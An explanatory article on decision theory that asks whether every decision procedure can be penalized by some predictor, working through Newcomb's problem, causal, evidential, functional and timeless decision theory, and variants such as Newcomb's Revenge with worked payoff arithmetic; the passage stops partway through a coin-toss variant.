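# Can every decision procedure be penalized by some predictor?

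## What are decision procedures and predictors, and what would it mean to penalize one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. A decision procedure is a rule that takes a description of a problem, along with the agent's beliefs and goals, and returns an act. In some decision problems, a predictor (often called Omega) forecasts the agent's choice before the agent makes it and sets the payoffs accordingly. A predictor penalizes a procedure when agents who follow it end up with less than agents who follow some other procedure in the same problem, even if they lose nothing they already had. For example, a procedure is penalized if its followers get $1,000 and followers of another procedure get $1 million.

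*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for turning any decision theory into a problem where its followers seem to do worse than someone else. It also gives several ways to resist the conclusion. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend a theory because its followers prosper, grant in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that no theory can beat all the others in every setting. They don't think this matters much, because they think some settings are not a fair test of a theory.

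### Newcomb's problem

Most of this discussion grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers. In *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine a being "in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The being put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing, and it has already made its prediction and left.

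| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But if the predictor is accurate, nearly all one-boxers get $1,000,000 and nearly all two-boxers get $1,000. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Opinion is still divided. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

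Three theories are relevant here, and under each the agent maximizes expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities the agent uses. Suppose, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

An agent following **causal decision theory (CDT)** chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the theory as requiring a causal link between act and outcome, not merely an evidential one. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, so p is the same for either choice. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the CDT agent takes both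 boxes whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, you choose the act with the highest expected value given that you take it. Given that you one-box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. Given that you two-box, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes and will probably get the $1,000,000.

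Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses the output that would be best if every instance of its decision procedure, including one inside a predictor, gave that output. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. If the function returns "one-box", the agent takes one box and the predictor, having modelled the function, very probably filled it. If the function returns "two-box", the agent takes both boxes and the predictor very probably left that box empty. The totals are again $990,000 and $11,000, so the FDT agent one-boxes.

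EDT and FDT agents do the same thing here for different reasons, but they act differently in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, a lesion causes people to love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, because the lesion causes the cancer whatever they decide and, crucially for FDT, no part of the lesion computes what the agent will decide. How much this counts against EDT is open to argument. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, points out in his critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that defenders of EDT think such cases would have to be very unusual before EDT agents went wrong in them.

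FDT has two earlier relatives. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT, 2010) adds a proposition about the output of the agent's own algorithm to the agent's causal model of the world. According to the Alignment Forum's explainer *Newcomb's Problem*, that logical fact affects both Omega's prediction and the agent's act. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, has the agent choose a whole policy (an act for every observation it might make) as if it had not yet observed anything. Followers of TDT and UDT one-box in Newcomb's problem, as followers of FDT do.

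### Theories, procedures and programs

A decision theory is a general account of which rule is right. A decision procedure is a rule definite enough that the problem, the beliefs and the goals determine its output. A program is a particular piece of code that runs a procedure. People often blur these distinctions when they say that a predictor "punishes CDT" or "simulates a TDT agent". Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read the equation for EDT as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice about what to consider, or as an algorithm a machine could execute step by step. A predictor needs the algorithm, because nobody can compute the output of a piece of advice.

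One decision theory can allow several procedures. An example is Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous in 1978. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming tomorrow. The agent can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Survival would be worth $1,000,000, but Death will be waiting in whichever city the agent picks. A CDT agent who expects to stay has a reason to flee, and once it expects to flee it has a reason to stay. It could reconsider a fixed number of times and then act on its last conclusion. Or it could use a method that the philosopher James Joyce endorses, and reach a state of belief in which both cities look equally good, which here means a 50.05% chance of staying. Both procedures follow causal decision theory, but they may lead to different cities.

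FDT has a different gap. An agent running it needs a map of which facts in the world depend on the output of which mathematical functions, including what would follow if a function returned something that it in fact does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this map as an input, and say that working it out is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good model of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. However serious this gap is, a problem said to defeat FDT actually defeats FDT combined with some way of filling in the map.

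Programs are even finer-grained than procedures, because two programs with quite different code can run the same procedure, just as two calculators of different design will both display 7336 when someone types in 6288 + 1048. A predictor might base its payoffs on the code, the procedure or the act, and which one it uses matters a good deal.

### How a predictor can work

Nothing about a predictor needs to be supernatural. It might rely on a mental model of the agent, on notes, or on a computer simulation. The cleanest case is an agent that is itself a deterministic program:

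1. The predictor obtains a copy of the program.
2. It feeds the copy the same description of the problem that the real agent will receive.
3. It reads off the copy's output and fills the boxes to match.
4. It presents the boxes to the original.

The original now performs the same computation on the same input as the copy, so it must produce the same output. The prediction is therefore always right, without any signal travelling backwards in time. If the copy is imperfect or the agent's choice involves genuine chance, the accuracy drops, perhaps to 99% or 80%, but the agent still faces the same kind of problem.

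This predictor studies the particular agent who will choose. A less demanding way to set up the boxes is to work out what some *named* procedure would do, fill the boxes accordingly, and offer them to every agent. Skalse stresses how little this requires. If an agent can use a theory to reach a decision, then somebody else can presumably compute that theory's output, even if you doubt that anyone could forecast a human being's choice in Newcomb's problem.

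### The claim

With these pieces in place, the claim under study is this:

*For every decision procedure D, there is a problem P in which followers of D get less than followers of some other procedure D′.*

Equivalently, no procedure does at least as well as every rival in every problem. D is chosen first, so the problem can be tailored to D, and the rival D′ to the problem. D′ might perform very badly in general, and it might differ for each D.

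In a problem with a predictor, how much an agent "gets" depends on whether you count from before or after the prediction. Consider Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. FDT agents would leave it, while CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes. Schwarz says that if you are looking at two full boxes, you fare better by following CDT, and he's right, since you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But CDT agents almost never see two full boxes, because the predictor expects them to take both. FDT agents therefore do far better when you count from before the prediction.

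The claim uses this longer count, so P includes whatever the predictor does as well as the moment of choice. Schwarz would say this way of scoring isn't neutral, and I don't think anyone has shown that it is. But FDT's defenders use it, so it is the right one for testing what they say.

The claim that every procedure can be penalized by some predictor is weaker than the claim that a single problem penalizes every procedure at once. In the comparative sense used here, a single problem usually can't do that. If a problem has finitely many possible payoffs and nobody randomizes, some procedure does at least as well as every other, so its followers are not penalized. Every procedure can still do badly. For example, every agent who faces Death in Damascus dies, but those who flee also spend $1,000 on the journey, so the problem penalizes only them.

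It also doesn't follow that all procedures do equally well overall. Every chess player has lost to somebody, but some players are still better than others. To conclude that procedures are equal overall because each one loses somewhere, one would need a way of weighing problems against each other, which the claim doesn't provide.

If P can be any problem, the claim is also trivially true, because a predictor could pay a million dollars to everyone except followers of D. The interesting question is how far one can restrict the allowed problems, for instance to those where payoffs depend only on what agents do, before the claim becomes false.

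### Why it matters

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for FDT, and they say the others get their force from the argument from utility, which is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter. Everyone can agree, they argue, that it would be good news to hear that she follows FDT, since she will do better in life. They suggest it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were a different one, which loving parents ought to hide from their children.

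If a predictor pays everyone except FDT agents, the situation is reversed, and the book to hide is the one about FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by limiting their claim to what they informally call fair problems, in which the agent has true beliefs about its situation and the payoff depends only on how it behaves in that problem. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

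Defenders of CDT have less at stake. They already accept that their agents leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, and many of them say that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, so another problem in which CDT agents end up poorer gives them little new to explain. A problem that pays only for acts and in which FDT agents end up poorer is much more awkward for FDT's defenders, because they recommend FDT on the grounds that its agents end up richer. They would then have to explain why the problem is not a fair test, or else base their argument on how FDT agents do across many problems instead of in each one.

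## What happens when a predictor pays people for their theory, or for two-boxing?

Everyone agrees that a predictor could pay everyone except the followers of one procedure. People disagree about whether this would tell us anything about the procedure, and about whether Newcomb's problem is a disguised version of the same setup. Critics of FDT support that comparison with problems in which the predictor gives the million to two-boxers. Some of these problems cost an FDT agent nothing. Others can cost it a million dollars, depending largely on what the predictor told its simulation.

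### Paying by procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the trick with a rule nobody would defend, which is to choose whichever act comes first alphabetically. The rule does badly in most problems and does well only by luck. If the options in Newcomb's problem are called "one-box" and "two-box", an alphabetical agent takes one box and probably gets the million. If they are called "take both" and "take one", it takes both and probably gets $1,000. But if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else, alphabetical agents do better than followers of CDT, EDT and FDT.

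*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a post by drnickbone on the forum LessWrong, describes a version aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory related to FDT. In "Discrimination", Omega presents the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in box A. It leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise puts $1 million in it.

| | Agent running TDT | Any other agent |
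|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A TDT agent who knows these rules will take both boxes. Box B is empty because the agent uses TDT, and leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't change that. CDT and EDT agents also take both boxes, but they get $1,001,000, a million dollars more than the TDT agent gets for the same choice.

It's hard to see how TDT gave its follower bad advice. A TDT agent could get at most $1,000 from these boxes, and it did. A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* distinguishes winning as much as you can from winning the most out of all possible agents. If Omega ran an ordinary Newcomb's problem but also gave every CDT agent a billion dollars regardless of its choice, a TDT agent couldn't get the billion. It could still choose between an option that brings $1,000,000 and one that brings $1,000, and a good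 theory should tell it to pick the million.

In one of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares raise against their own theory, FDT, the agent has no choice to make. A mind reader gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that it follows EDT. An FDT agent who meets her gets nothing, whatever it does.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is the right view. In a milder version, which he describes as the actual world, if you adopt FDT and spend time around academic philosophers, they will think you're silly and this will make you sad. The torture law punishes a belief and not a procedure, so it would spare someone who reasons in FDT's way without having heard of it, but punish a believer who always two-boxes out of habit. This distinction matters little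 here. Believers are punished whatever they decide about boxes, cigarettes or lunch, so FDT's advice about those things is no worse than it was before the law passed.

These cases are all coherent. A predictor with access to an agent's code could in principle sort agents by procedure and pay them accordingly, though it might fail to detect a near copy of the procedure. For the penalty not to depend on the agent's choices, the predictor has to examine the procedure itself. If the mind reader identifies EDT followers by forecasting what they would choose, she is predicting acts, and their choices matter again. The agent also needs to know which procedure it runs. An EDT agent who wasn't sure might refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem partly because refusing is typical of EDT agents, and so would be evidence that it gets the mind reader's million. An agent who expects the predictor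 might also change its procedure beforehand, which is a different choice from the ones the predictor ignores.

Each of these cases can just as easily be reversed. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, describes a predictor named Omnomnom, who puts $1,000,000 in the box if and only if you use CDT, and another named Ompalompa, who does so if and only if you use FDT. Each predictor leaves agents who use the other theory with nothing. Similarly, Omega could empty box B for CDT agents instead of TDT agents, the mind reader could pay followers of FDT, and the government could torture people who believe in CDT. If the torture law counts against FDT, the reversed law counts against CDT, and we learn nothing from either about how to choose.

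Bentham's Bulldog has a point against anyone who claims without qualification that FDT gets you the most utility, because the torture law is a counterexample. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim this. They say of the reverse case, in which someone punishes agents for using CDT, that CDT's poor result "hardly tells us which theory is better for *making decisions*".

A defender of CDT may say that Newcomb's problem belongs on the same list, since its predictor pays people for being EDT or FDT agents, much as the other predictor pays people for being alphabetical. Yudkowsky and Soares find the analogy tenuous, because Newcomb's predictor pays for one-boxing regardless of how the agent reaches that decision. A CDT agent who had bound itself to one-boxing before the prediction would collect the million, and so would someone who always takes one box out of superstition. Omnomnom's counterpart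 Ompalompa would pay neither of them.

### Paying for two-boxing in the same problem

If Newcomb's predictor rewards people only for their acts, another predictor could reward two-boxing instead. Suppose it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take both boxes in this very problem, and that it's right 99% of the time, as before.

| | Predictor expected two-boxing (box full) | Predictor expected one-boxing (box empty) |
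|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The four amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Only the prediction that goes with each column has changed.

A CDT agent takes both boxes because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction. For an EDT agent, two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, while one-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. An FDT agent calculates the same two values because the predictor has modelled its decision function. All three therefore take both boxes and expect $991,000, so the FDT agent does no worse than the others.

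People who one-box whatever the rules are do lose here. FDT agents don't behave that way, though writers on both sides call them "one-boxers" for short, which can mislead. As a commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out, an FDT agent will take both boxes as soon as taking only one is plainly a mistake.

A predictor can hurt FDT agents by rewarding two-boxers only if it uses a problem where FDT agents don't two-box. Newcomb's problem is one, but its rules already determine who gets the million, so the predictor has to pay agents in a separate problem for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

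### Paying for two-boxing in another problem

Bentham's Bulldog describes such a case. Someone offers you a box, and a predictor has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's problem. The predictor put a million dollars in the box if you would two-box and nothing if you would one-box, so here the two-boxers get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares had mentioned much the same case in 2017, as another thing their mind reader might do.

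Other writers keep the visible $1,000, so that the agent still has something to choose. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls the result the "Inverse Newcomb's Problem". Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it "Newcomb's Revenge" and makes the predictor a demon. Everybody should take both boxes in both versions, and Schwarz said in a 2023 reply to a reader that everybody would. People committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, and those committed to two-boxing in it get $1,001,000.

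This predictor pays agents who would two-box in a different problem from the one they face, whatever theory they hold. An EDT agent therefore loses along with the FDT agent, while someone who would take both boxes for reasons unrelated to decision theory gets the full amount.

Bentham's Bulldog expects FDT's defenders to call this unfair, and he answers that Newcomb's problem is "unfair in precisely this way", since it also ties the money in a box to your judgment about a decision problem. This is a better argument than it may look at first. In *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, the two problems are one story with a fork near the end:

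1. Omega predicts how the agent would respond to the standard Newcomb's problem.
2. With this prediction in hand, Omega stands in front of box B and decides whether to put the $1,000,000 inside.
3. In the standard problem, Omega fills the box if the prediction was "one-box". In the inverse problem, it fills the box if the prediction was "two-box".

The two cases are identical until the third step, since Omega has examined the same agent and found the same disposition. After that step, the box is closed in both cases, and nothing the agent does will change what's in it. If paying for the two-boxing disposition is a dirty trick, why is paying for the one-boxing disposition a test of rationality? Schwarz makes almost the same point. His original demon in effect gives a million to anyone it believes is disposed to one-box, his vengeful demon does the same for people disposed to two-box, and he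 sees no relevant difference between them.

A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* observes that a decision theory is a strategy for responding to decision problems, so a predictor that simulates you in one learns something about your theory. The commenter asks why it should matter that the predictor in Discrimination checks for TDT openly, while Newcomb's predictor discriminates against CDT implicitly.

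Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a defender of FDT can't save the claim by narrowing it to say that FDT gets you the most utility out of whatever is downstream of your decision algorithm. A defender of CDT can likewise say that CDT gets you the most utility causally, and a defender of EDT can say that EDT gets you the most utility evidentially. Each theory does best by its own standard, so he thinks it begs the question to treat success by one of these standards as settling the matter.

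*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* adds up each agent's earnings across the standard and inverse problems, on the grounds that neither problem is more likely than the other. With a predictor who makes no mistakes, the CDT agent earns $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000, and the FDT agent earns $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000. Each agent gets the million once, so the CDT agent finishes ahead by the $1,000 that the FDT agent left behind in the standard problem.

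FDT's defenders can reply that the predictor forecasts a different act in each problem. In Newcomb's problem, it forecasts the choice the agent is now making. If the predictor is perfect, every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000, so what people do in the problem determines what they earn. In the inverse problem everybody takes both boxes, yet some get $1,001,000 and others get $1,000, depending on what they would have done in another problem. A causal decision theorist can verify this without conceding anything to FDT. So Newcomb's problem isn't unfair in this particular way, even if there are other objections to it.

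A commenter under *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar point about how to write the problems down. Newcomb's problem fits in a single game tree because the forecast refers to a choice in that tree. The inverse problem has to either refer to Newcomb's problem from outside or contain the whole Newcomb tree. The commenter says that if it contains the tree, it becomes a legitimate decision problem, and FDT gets it right.

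Another commenter reduces the inverse problem to a brain scan, after which Omega hands you either $1,001,000 or $1,000 and leaves. The post's author accepts this and regrets having called it a "problem", but then reduces Newcomb's problem in the same way. Omega scans your brain, then hands you at most $1,000 if you would two-box or at least $1,000,000 if you would one-box. These amounts are limits rather than exact payouts because the agent in Newcomb's problem still has to choose an act. A causal decision theorist thinks that choice makes a difference of $1,000 and can't affect whether the agent gets the million, while a functional decision theorist thinks it also determines what the scan found.

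As far as I can tell, the argument gets stuck here. The reply identifies a real difference, not one invented to save FDT, but it doesn't show that the difference should matter to a rational agent. If you already think that in Newcomb's problem the agent's choice is merely correlated with whether the million is there, as smoking is with cancer in the smoking lesion problem, you'll think both predictors pay for a trait the agent can no longer change. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore right that FDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem aren't a neutral argument for FDT, but by the same standard, the two-boxers' winnings in the inverse problem aren't a neutral argument against it.

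### What the simulated agent knows

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes how the predictor could know what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The post calls Bentham's Bulldog's case "Newcomb's Revenge", a name his own post doesn't use, and calls the predictor Omicron. Omicron runs a perfect simulation of you in which you meet Omega, who announces an ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulated you takes both boxes, Omicron puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. The real you then meets Omicron, hears that this is Newcomb's Revenge, and chooses.

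| | Simulated agent one-boxes | Simulated agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent one-boxes | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The real agent and the simulated agent run the same procedure, but they receive different descriptions, so the procedure can return a different act for each. An FDT agent who knows the whole set-up can work out both acts in advance:

1. On hearing Omicron's description, two-boxing adds $1,000 whatever the simulation did. So it should two-box.
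2. In this set-up, the only instance that ever hears Omega's description is the one inside Omicron's simulation. If that instance two-boxes, Omicron fills the real box. So it should two-box there too.

The agent gets $1,001,000, which is the best result in the table and the same amount a CDT agent gets. FDT agents one-box when they believe somebody's description of Newcomb's problem, but this agent knows that anyone claiming to be Omega is part of Omicron's test, so it two-boxes. A commenter under *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* had predicted this behaviour, saying that if the reversed problem is explained to an FDT agent, so that it knows which problem it has to win, it will two-box in the regular one as well.

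Omicron can still make the FDT agent lose by deceiving its simulated instance. If that instance believes it faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem, it one-boxes, and Omicron leaves the real box empty. Even if the real agent fully understands the situation, it can then get only the visible $1,000. A deceived CDT instance two-boxes, as it would have done anyway, and the real CDT agent gets $1,001,000.

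One reader objected that it seemed reasonable to require the *real* agent to know the rules, but strange to require this of the simulated agent. If the simulated agent can tell that it's a simulation, its behaviour is little evidence of what the real agent would do in a real Newcomb's problem, which is what the predictor wanted to find out. The post's author answered that neither instance learns which one it is, and that each just has accurate beliefs about what simulations exist. The reader wasn't satisfied, because an agent who knows that the real game is probably Revenge and then hears Newcomb's problem described can conclude that it's probably in a simulation.

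The reader seems to be right about this. An informed simulation answers a different question from the one Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog had in mind. Their predictors don't need a simulation at all. Schwarz's demon tries to detect what you would do in Newcomb's problem, and it could do this by looking up how you played a genuine one last year. Nobody would have lied to you, but you would lose because you took one box without knowing that a demon would later penalize you for it. So for the FDT agent to lose, the instance that determines the prediction has to be deceived, or at least unaware of what its answer will be used for.

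*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* sets deception aside for a more general reason, which is that deception can make any theory lose. Suppose someone tells you option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend A and get nothing, while "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever CDT would do, gets the $10.

Newcomb's Revenge has a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology. A predictor named Omelette simulates the agent's decision in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the real box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The real agent again takes both boxes whatever its theory, so the FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000.

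It's worth asking what happens in the Apology if Omelette tells the simulated agent the truth. A simulated CDT agent who knows the set-up can see that its choice will *cause* Omelette to fill or not to fill the real box. If it wants the real agent to have the money, it will one-box. So the two theories come out like this:

| | Revenge, simulation informed | Revenge, simulation deceived | Apology, simulation informed | Apology, simulation deceived |
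|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

With informed simulations the theories tie in both problems, and with deceived ones each theory loses once.

The tie may be a problem for FDT's defenders. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that if agents know they might be simulations, CDT agents will one-box in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem too. If a CDT agent thinks it's equally likely to be the real agent or the simulated one, one-boxing gives it a 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 payment, and two-boxing gives it a 50% chance of gaining an extra $1,000, so it one-boxes. CDT and FDT would then recommend the same choice in the problem that was supposed to distinguish them.

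Bentham's Bulldog rejects this way of thinking. He says he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm because he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. He adds that a self-interested agent inside a simulation wouldn't care about the person outside it. The claim about consciousness doesn't weaken FDT much, because FDT only needs the simulation and the real agent to compute the same function. It doesn't need the agent to wonder which one it is. The point about self-interest is harder to dismiss, because a simulated agent that cares only about what happens to itself has no reason to help fill a box in Omicron's room, whichever theory it follows. The informed columns in the table assume that both instances want the real agent to get rich.

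### When either problem might come up

An agent who hears Newcomb's problem described might not know whether it's real or a simulation run by someone like Omicron. The comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* include an example from its author with two problems, a "Mini Newcomb" with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a "Bloody Revenge" with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. The result of Bloody Revenge depends on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb. If both are possible and the agent cares equally about them, FDT tells it to two-box in Mini Newcomb, giving up $999 there for the sake of $1 billion in Bloody Revenge. The author concludes that a problem like Mini Newcomb has no answer until someone specifies which problems are possible and how much weight each one gets.

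With the usual stakes, we can calculate how likely Revenge has to be before FDT changes its answer. No source works out this case, so the arithmetic from here on is this reference's own. Suppose the predictor never errs, and the agent knows that the game is Newcomb's Revenge with prior probability q and the ordinary Newcomb's problem otherwise. If the agent hears Revenge described, it takes both boxes. What should it do if it hears Newcomb's problem described?

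- If its procedure returns "one-box", it gets $1,000,000 when the game is Newcomb's problem. When the game is Revenge, the simulated instance has one-boxed and the real agent gets $1,000. The expected total is (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + q × $1,000.
- If its procedure returns "two-box", it gets $1,000 when the game is Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 when the game is Revenge. The expected total is (1 − q) × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000.

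One-boxing is better when (1 − q) × $999,000 is greater than q × $1,000,000, so q must be less than 999/1999, or about 0.49975. The threshold is just under one half because the two problems offer nearly the same reward for opposite behaviour, and the visible $1,000 slightly favours two-boxing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the threshold is almost the same, at 979/1959, or about 0.49974.

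| Probability of Revenge (q) | Expected total if it one-boxes on Newcomb's description | Expected total if it two-boxes | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| 0.1 | $900,100 | $101,000 | One-box |
| 0.4 | $600,400 | $401,000 | One-box |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 | Two-box |
| 0.9 | $100,900 | $901,000 | Two-box |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-box |

q must be the probability from before the agent hears anything. In Newcomb's problem, two instances hear the Newcomb description (the real agent and the predictor's model of it), while in Revenge only the simulated one does. An agent might therefore think that hearing the description makes Newcomb's problem more likely, and give it double weight. But the two instances share a single payout, so this would count the same million twice. The threshold would rise to about two thirds, and at q = 0.6 the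 agent would one-box for an expected $400,600 when two-boxing would have given it $601,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a form of FDT that chooses a whole policy, with an act for every input. Choosing the policy from the prior avoids the mistake.

The row for q = 0.5 explains the totals in *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*. The post gives FDT $1,001,000 and CDT $1,002,000 over the standard and inverse problems combined, and the two totals in the row are half of those amounts. But if an FDT agent knows that the two problems are equally likely, it two-boxes in both and ties with CDT at $1,002,000. The post's FDT agent falls $1,000 behind only because it one-boxes as if Newcomb's problem were the only one it could face.

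A CDT agent who is sure that it isn't a simulation two-boxes in every row, so an FDT agent with the right value of q never has a lower expected total than the CDT agent. The FDT agent can still end up poorer on a particular occasion. At q = 0.1 it one-boxes, and one time in ten the game turns out to be Revenge and it gets $1,000 where the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. It would still make the same choice again, because before the game is drawn its expected total is almost $800,000 higher.

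If the agent believes that q is 0.1 when it's really 0.9, it one-boxes and can expect $100,900, while the CDT agent can expect $901,000. FDT doesn't supply the value of q, just as CDT doesn't supply the probability of rain. Schwarz thinks that without more information about the world we can't say which demon we're more likely to meet. A reader replied that people decide whether to trust each other all the time, that being trustworthy is a lot like one-boxing, and that vengeful demons are rare.

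## Can a predictor penalize a procedure while paying only for acts?

A predictor can penalize a procedure while paying only for acts, and unlike the predictors in Discrimination and Newcomb's Revenge, it doesn't need to examine the agent who is choosing. Omega can fill the boxes according to what one named procedure would do in this same problem, and then let any agent choose. Two agents who take the same box get the same amount, but followers of the named procedure can still end up poorer than everyone else.

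### Boxes filled by simulating a TDT agent

*Problematic Problems for TDT* offers two such constructions. In Problem 1, Omega presents box A, which holds $1,000, and a closed box B. Omega truthfully announces that it has already simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left box B empty if the agent took both.

| | Simulated TDT agent one-boxed | Simulated TDT agent two-boxed |
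|---|---|---|
| Real agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Real agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the amounts from Newcomb's problem, but the column now depends on what a TDT agent does, whoever the real agent is.

According to the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a TDT agent chooses as though it controlled every instance of the computation it runs, so it treats the simulated choice and its own as a single output. If that output is "one-box", box B is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it is "two-box", box B is empty and the agent gets $1,000. So the agent takes one box.

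A CDT agent can follow this reasoning and conclude that box B is full. Because its own choice has no effect on what a TDT agent did, the CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent does the same. It would one-box in Newcomb's problem, where its choice is evidence about the prediction, but here it already knows what the simulated agent chose, so its own choice gives it no further evidence.

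The TDT agent also knows that box B is full but still leaves $1,000 behind. The loss can be much larger, because TDT recommends one-boxing as long as box A holds less than box B. With $999,999 in box A, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and everyone else gets $1,999,999.

TDT agents could avoid falling behind if TDT prescribed taking both boxes. The simulated agent would then take both as well, box B would be empty, and every agent would leave with $1,000. This would cost each TDT agent $999,000 and each of its rivals $1,000,000. drnickbone considers such a policy in a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* (2012), on the grounds that if TDT agents never let anyone beat them, they might come to dominate the population of agents, which could be worth more to them in the long run. A commenter replies that a TDT agent would already do this if hurting its competitors were worth the cost. Otherwise,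 it should take the larger reward, even if a rival gets more.

Another commenter on the original post argues that the TDT agent comes out ahead if we count the simulated agent's winnings. The simulated and real TDT agents each win $1,000,000, which together is more than the CDT agent's $1,001,000. But Omega only needs to know what the simulated agent chooses, so it can end the simulation before paying anything. If only the real agent's money counts, the TDT agent wins $1,000 less than the CDT agent.

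Problem 1 doesn't penalize every theory. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, which takes both boxes, then box B is empty and the most anyone can get is $1,000. The CDT agent gets that too, so it isn't penalized.

### Tossing a coin to decide whom to simulate

One might complain that Problem 1 singles out TDT agents, since only their choice is tied to the contents of box B. A commenter describes a variant that treats CDT and TDT alike. Omega tosses a fair coin and doesn't reveal how it landed. If it lands heads, Omega simulates a CDT agent in this problem, and if tails, a TDT agent. As before, Omega fills box B only if the simulated agent one-boxes.

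A CDT agent who is sure that it's the real agent takes both boxes. A TDT agent considers its two possible outputs. If TDT returns "one-box", box B is full whenever the coin landed tails, so one-boxing is worth $500,000. If TDT returns "two-box", box B is empty either way and the agent gets $1,000. It therefore one-boxes, and the averages are:

- **TDT agent:** 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
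- **CDT agent:** 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The commenter puts the CDT agent's expected payoff at $500,500, but that figure includes the visible $1,000 only half the time, even though the agent gets it whichever way the coin lands.

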